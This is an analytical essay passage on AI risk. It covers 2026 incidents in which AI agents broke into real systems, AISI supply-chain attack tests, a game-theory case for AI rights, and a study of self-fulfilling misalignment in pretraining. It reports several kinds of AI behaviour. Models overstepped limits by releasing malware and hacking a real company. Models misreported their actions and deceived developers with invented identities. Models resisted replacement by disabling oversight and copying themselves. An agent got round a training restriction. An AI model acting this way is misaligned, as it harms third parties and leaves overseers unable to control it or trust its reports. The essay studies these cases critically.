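- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library. It had noted that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems before the library removed it about an hour later.
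- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the company was real and stopped.

Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This fairly describes much of what happened, because an attack on an imaginary company would have been what the testers wanted. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had recognized that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic replies that the model assumed this was part of the challenge, but a careful employee would have stopped to ask. Anthropic is also judging its own product, and in July it was still discussing an independent review with METR.

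These models needed less skill than the agents at Hugging Face. They used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusions. So an AI can do harm without being superhuman if its target is poorly defended.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how often Claude would misbehave given the chance, because most of the runs presumably never led to a real system. In the six that did, only the research model identified the system as real and stopped.

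Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests hostility. Mythos 5 didn't know of the security company whose credentials it obtained, because the company's scanner had installed the software automatically. The case also complicates the worry that a dangerous AI will behave well whenever it recognizes a test, because Mythos 5 did something harmful when it thought it was being tested. Misbehaviour in a test is weaker evidence of bad goals if the AI believed nobody could get hurt, but that belief is dangerous when it is mistaken.

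In both of these cases, the tests caused the harm, and much of it fell on organizations that were neither the AI's makers nor its customers. Hanson had expected makers and customers to test an AI carefully because they would suffer most of the harm it did.

### A cancelled release and a controlled test

On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and telling users what it had done. In some tests, the model gave inaccurate accounts of its actions.

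The model had also become less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task gets hard. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. This suggests an ordinary explanation for the fault. Customers want an assistant that gets round obstacles, and such an assistant can treat a rule as another obstacle. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says OpenAI plans to investigate the cause.

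Here the model's goals again diverged from what the developer wanted, and its greater ability to work alone made the divergence more serious. None of these accounts mentions hostility. They also give no rates, so it is hard to tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has published test results for GPT-6 Astra, the related model that OpenAI did release. It ran several OpenAI models through simulated cybersecurity scenarios and counted how often each one completed an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which harms a target by tampering with software that the target relies on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests, in 0%. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive software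 developers. In some tests it went ahead with the attack even though its instructions said that anything not on a list was out of bounds.

A test like this is better than the incidents for comparing models, because AISI chose the scenarios and could run them many times. But OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and AISI accepts that the models may have behaved differently because they realized they were in a simulation. AISI also counted completed attacks, so the results reflect skill as well as willingness. A less skilled model might attempt just as many attacks and complete fewer.

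By contrast, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions and stay within its authorized scope. Both findings could be right if Astra obeys more often in most situations but does more damage when it disobeys. eWeek adds that Astra's chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, is harder to monitor. Most of the evidence about the Hugging Face agents' motives comes from such text, so a similar investigation of newer models might reveal less.

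### Faulty tests, careless people and human examples

People who don't think these cases reveal anything worrying about AI can attribute the behaviour to the tests. METR agrees that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat, and Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had explained what was allowed. Both companies had also switched off safeguards they normally use with the public.

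The faulty tests gave the models an opportunity and an incentive to attack, but they don't explain why agents that recognized the attack as out of scope carried on. Ordinary work also includes impossible assignments and unclear instructions, so a safe assistant has to behave safely even when its instructions are flawed.

Others can blame the break-in on negligence. OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's own technical report dates the agents' first unexpected communications to May. In early July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, wiped the system they had been using, and approved new experiments on 7 July, but by the next day the agents had set up another message board.

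This criticism is justified, but an incident can involve both negligence and goal divergence. A dog that bites a passer-by has still bitten someone, even if its owner is at fault for leaving the gate open. Negligence matters more for predicting future incidents, because careful companies might prevent most of them. OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation and monitoring of everything its agents do, including their chains of thought. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be offline during training got round a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

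Another possibility is that the models were imitating people. They learned from human writing, which is full of cheats, hackers and loyal gangs, and agents that volunteer to sacrifice themselves for the team sound a lot like characters in it. If so, the behaviour is less alien than it looks, but no less harmful.

Training by reward is at least as plausible a cause. A reader of Planned Obsolescence, a blog where one of the investigators discussed the attack, suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it.

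### How far the evidence reaches

The incidents show that training can produce systems that knowingly do what their developers have ruled out, which was previously only a prediction in the argument for concern about AI risk. The premise that agents with different goals will seek similar means also has some support, because 66 of the 100 agents METR examined wanted credentials or shared infrastructure that might be useful later.

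These incidents fell far short of catastrophe. The systems were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the records suggests that they sought power over people for its own sake or planned to keep it. They made many mistakes, and people shut them out within days. The investigator who wrote on Planned Obsolescence called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That depends on whether later systems keep the same faults as they become more powerful, and the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor and worse at staying within limits, but the only Claude model that recognized a real target and stopped was the newest of the three. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

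These incidents also can't explain why the public was already afraid. Many of the Americans in the YouGov survey that Hanson quoted were worried about extinction in 2023, three years before the attack on Hugging Face became public. Their fear may have come from films, expert warnings or a dislike of strange minds, and people who were afraid for a bad reason in 2023 could now cite a better one without having changed their minds. Pollsters could learn more by surveying the same people before and after an incident and testing whether their fear depends on what the AI did or only on hearing that an AI did it.

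## Can treating AI as an enemy make it one?

Fear of AI could conceivably turn AI into an enemy, much as Frankenstein's creature hurt nobody until people had driven him away. In his Quillette essay, Robin Hanson warns that enslaved AIs may revolt and cause "great death and destruction". He notes that slavery isn't a popular economic strategy today, so he thinks the main danger is that people will refuse to free AIs out of fear.

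Hanson also thinks owners would lose little by freeing their AIs. Because AIs are easy to copy, competition among them would keep their wages close to what it costs to run them, so an owner would make little profit from an AI's labour. People could live well by owning other things, such as land, patents and hardware.

This argument is good for AIs that resent working for somebody else, but weaker for an AI that wants something harmful. A company that frees such an AI gives up the chance to correct it, and low wages don't reduce that loss.

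Fear of AI could also do damage even if the AI felt no resentment. An AI with its own goals might attack people because it expects them to attack it, or an AI that is still learning how to behave might learn to act like a villain from what people write about AIs.

### A game in which both sides attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, use game theory to work out what AIs and humans would do if each pursued only their own goals. They consider AIs of "moderate" power, which are too strong for people to control reliably but not strong enough to be sure of winning a war.

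Under current law, an AI is its maker's property. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company will want to replace it with one that shares 80%, and the law lets the company delete or retrain the old one at will. An AI that could plan ahead would have reason to resist, like Omohundro's chess robot. Governments would probably help the company, so the AI would have reason to disable them too. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to other computers after being told that systems with different goals would replace them.

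In the game, each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. AIs attack by doing anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Neither side has much reason to launch a limited attack, because a damaged opponent could recover and strike back. Salib and Goldstein made up the payoff values, and only their ranking matters.

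| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs expect humans to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If they expect humans to leave them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AIs do better by attacking either way, and so do humans, because the table is symmetrical. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium.

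In this version of the game, the two sides go to war because they want to use the same resources for different purposes, not because they fear each other. A side that felt perfectly safe would still gain 2,000 by attacking, and people who overcame their fear and left the AIs alone would end up with nothing.

Salib and Goldstein therefore agree with defenders of AI risk concern that the danger comes from AIs having different goals from people. They expect this to happen because training often goes wrong. In a boat-racing video game, for example, developers rewarded an AI for hitting balloons, and it went round in circles hitting them instead of finishing the race. They add that even obedient AIs could fight if rival groups of people gave them conflicting goals. The strategic situation would be the same whatever the AIs were made of and whether or not they were conscious.

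### From war to trade

Several obvious remedies fail. The threat of punishment won't deter AIs that already expect people to delete them. A peace treaty won't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A right not to be deleted looks more promising. Salib and Goldstein suppose that when humans exploit AIs and the AIs obey, this right leaves the AIs with 1,500 and the humans with 3,500. The AIs would then rather obey than fight, which would leave them with 1,000, and the humans would rather exploit the AIs than leave them alone and get 3,000.

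That arrangement is fragile. If a one-sided attack had been worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have had only 3,999 to divide. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obeying worthwhile and humans need more than 3,000 to make exploiting worthwhile, so no division would satisfy both. Humans could also abolish the right when it became a burden. Kindness alone wouldn't make people safe either, because if they stopped exploiting the AIs, the AIs would gain by attacking them.

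Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs some of the rights corporations have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it. An AI might invent a vaccine for a company in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. A court could enforce a deal of that size, and both sides would benefit.

In their example, each side gains 3 from each deal. One deal is worth far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but 1,667 deals are worth 5,001, and trade can continue after that. The game then looks like this:

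| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs trade | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now an equilibrium, because neither side gains by attacking a partner who will keep trading. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium too, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. So in this game, fear can start a war that neither side wants. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

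The more valuable trade is to the AIs, the more they must fear a human attack before they do better to attack first. If trade is worth 5,100 to them in total, they do better to attack first when they think the chance of a human attack is above about 9%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%.

This second game supports the critics' remedy. Hanson describes othering as people trying to present a united front by refusing to trade or negotiate with outsiders as they do with one another. In Salib and Goldstein's model, that refusal would remove the peaceful equilibrium and leave both sides with the payoffs in the first table.

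Salib and Goldstein also offer evidence that trade reduces violence between human groups. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between them today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had roughly similar abilities and needs, and even between such groups trade doesn't always prevent war, as when Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners.

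### Would AIs keep their side of the bargain?

A long future of trade is valuable only to an AI that expects to be around for it, or expects successors with the same goals. Companies regularly retire old models, and a single model can run as thousands of copies with different instructions. It isn't clear whether a bank account would belong to the model or to each copy.

Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as one player. They defend this by suggesting that copies of the first human-level AI might share goals and coordinate. If the copies don't, a bargain with one AI may not restrain the others. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that having many AIs with rights would be an advantage, because they would share humans' interest in stopping any AI that tried to take over. METR found no agent that alerted a human to the attack on Hugging Face, but those agents had no property to protect.

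Impatience is a bigger problem than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more deals. But with their own numbers, discounting could prevent peace. If the first deal is worth 3 to an AI and each later deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000. Reaching the 5,000 needed for peace would take more valuable deals, not just more of them. The same is true if there is a 0.1% risk before each new deal that the company will delete the AI.

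A contract also does little to restrain a partner who has become much stronger. Salib and Goldstein accept that giving AIs rights would not protect people from an AI that could defeat them while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from them. But they think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful for this to happen, partly because war destroys resources. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting. If they avoided the war, each could take 40% and they could divide the remaining 20%.

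The same arithmetic is less comforting if the AI has a 95% chance of winning. It could then expect 76% from a war, and humans 4%. Both sides would still prefer a settlement, but humans might have to accept one that gave them little more than 4%.

Their other reason is comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in earnings, so it makes sense to pay a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers, even if it could do the job better itself.

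Whether an AI would have reason to hire people depends on which resource it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, so an AI short of chips could hire people and save the chips for its own work. People do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have reason to seize the supply and let them starve. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that a job pays enough to live on. In Hanson's example, horses could no longer earn their keep once cars arrived.

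### Rights and the off-switch

Rights might help an AI become powerful enough to start a war that people would have no chance of winning. It could use its earnings to buy chips, political influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights can only make war less likely.

That reply relies on the first table, but in reality people might keep the AI under control, correct its goals or decide not to build it. Salib and Goldstein say it might be wise to ban building dangerous AIs until they can be made safe, but they doubt a ban is feasible.

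They also assume that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. A real AI might keep its earnings, so it could trade peacefully for years and attack once it expected little more from future deals.

To guard against this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to invest in weapons or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and could make them keep records for regulators. They also advise against giving AIs general rights to privacy or to copy themselves. An AI that broke the rules could lose money or its permission to trade, and AIs now have neither to lose.

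Salib and Goldstein want to grant AIs rights early, while they are still weak, to show that people intend to cooperate. They aren't very worried about acting too soon, because they expect people to cancel the rights if AIs do something terrifying. But rights that people can easily cancel won't reassure an AI much, and making them irrevocable would be dangerous.

*Against Coercion* leans towards reassurance. It proposes that an AI should own its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the computing power it needs to exist, and that this right should be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. People would extend such rights gradually, as each side showed the other that it could be trusted.

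*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) addresses experts' worry that rights would make it illegal to shut down a dangerous AI. It replies that human rights conflict all the time and that the law has ways of balancing them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that taking an AI offline temporarily, unlike imprisoning a person, may do it no lasting harm. But the AIs in the game are also trying to avoid permanent deletion and retraining. If a court could order those, an AI that expected to lose its case would still have a reason to attack first.

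Salib and Goldstein's argument rests on a simple model that few people have tested or extended. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post that builds on it, says there is almost no other formal modelling of conflict between humans and human-level AIs. Giving AIs rights also faces political obstacles. *Consider granting AIs freedom* proposes giving AIs many of the rights of adult humans, but admits that the idea seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

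### Learning to be the villain

The AIs in Salib and Goldstein's game already have firm goals and respond to what people do, but what people write could affect an AI whose goals are still forming. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns from text that includes novels, news articles and research papers about AIs that lie and seize power. When developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it may act like the AIs in those texts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

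Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They compared four kinds of training text:

- ordinary text, mostly from the web
- the same kind of text without most discussion of AI or of evil nonhuman minds such as HAL 9000
- ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs make harmful choices
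- ordinary text plus invented documents in which AIs make good choices

The invented documents made up about 1% of the text. The researchers gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers left the situations in the other 1,503 out of the documents to test whether any effect would spread to new situations.

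| Training text | Bad choices on covered questions | Bad choices on held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The bad examples had a small effect on the covered questions and none on the held-back ones. The model that made the bad choice 51% of the time may have been indifferent rather than malicious, since choosing at random would produce about the same result. The good examples had a much larger effect, which spread to the held-back questions.

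Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same further training as assistants. The model that had read extra bad examples now made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Perhaps it had learned to recognize bad behaviour, which made the behaviour easier to train away. But some models that got the bad examples only late in pretraining stayed worse. The benefit of good examples lasted. When the researchers instructed the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

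These results don't show that warnings in themselves do harm. The bad examples included research papers, news articles, lectures, science fiction and film summaries, but in all of them an AI chose the harmful option. The main comparison combines these forms, so we can't tell from it whether a sober warning has the same effect as a thriller. A warning that explains how training can fail, without portraying an AI that misbehaves, might not have this effect.

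Removing text was an equally imprecise test, because the filter took out discussion of AI in general as well as portrayals of AI as a villain. The improvement could have come from removing either. Tice and colleagues also think the filtered model probably had little information about why an AI might deceive people, and it may not have identified what an AI could gain from the bad options.

Many of the good examples also discussed danger. They described an AI that considered a harmful action, rejected it and explained why. Training a model on a lot of text about how AIs might go wrong can evidently improve its behavior, if the AIs in the text make the right choice.

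The models were far smaller than those that leading companies sell, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of working with real tools. A training run took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the researchers trained each main version only once. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance. The models' further training was also simpler than what leading companies use. Nobody has shown that stories about hostile AI contributed to the break-ins of 2026.

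Developers can address this concern by adding examples of AI behaving well to the training data, without asking anyone to write less about dangerous AI. The model trained on such examples alongside the usual warnings and killer-robot stories behaved much better than the one trained on almost nothing about AI. Developers also don't have to retrain a model from scratch. When Tice and colleagues added the examples only in the last 1% of pretraining, the finished model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout.
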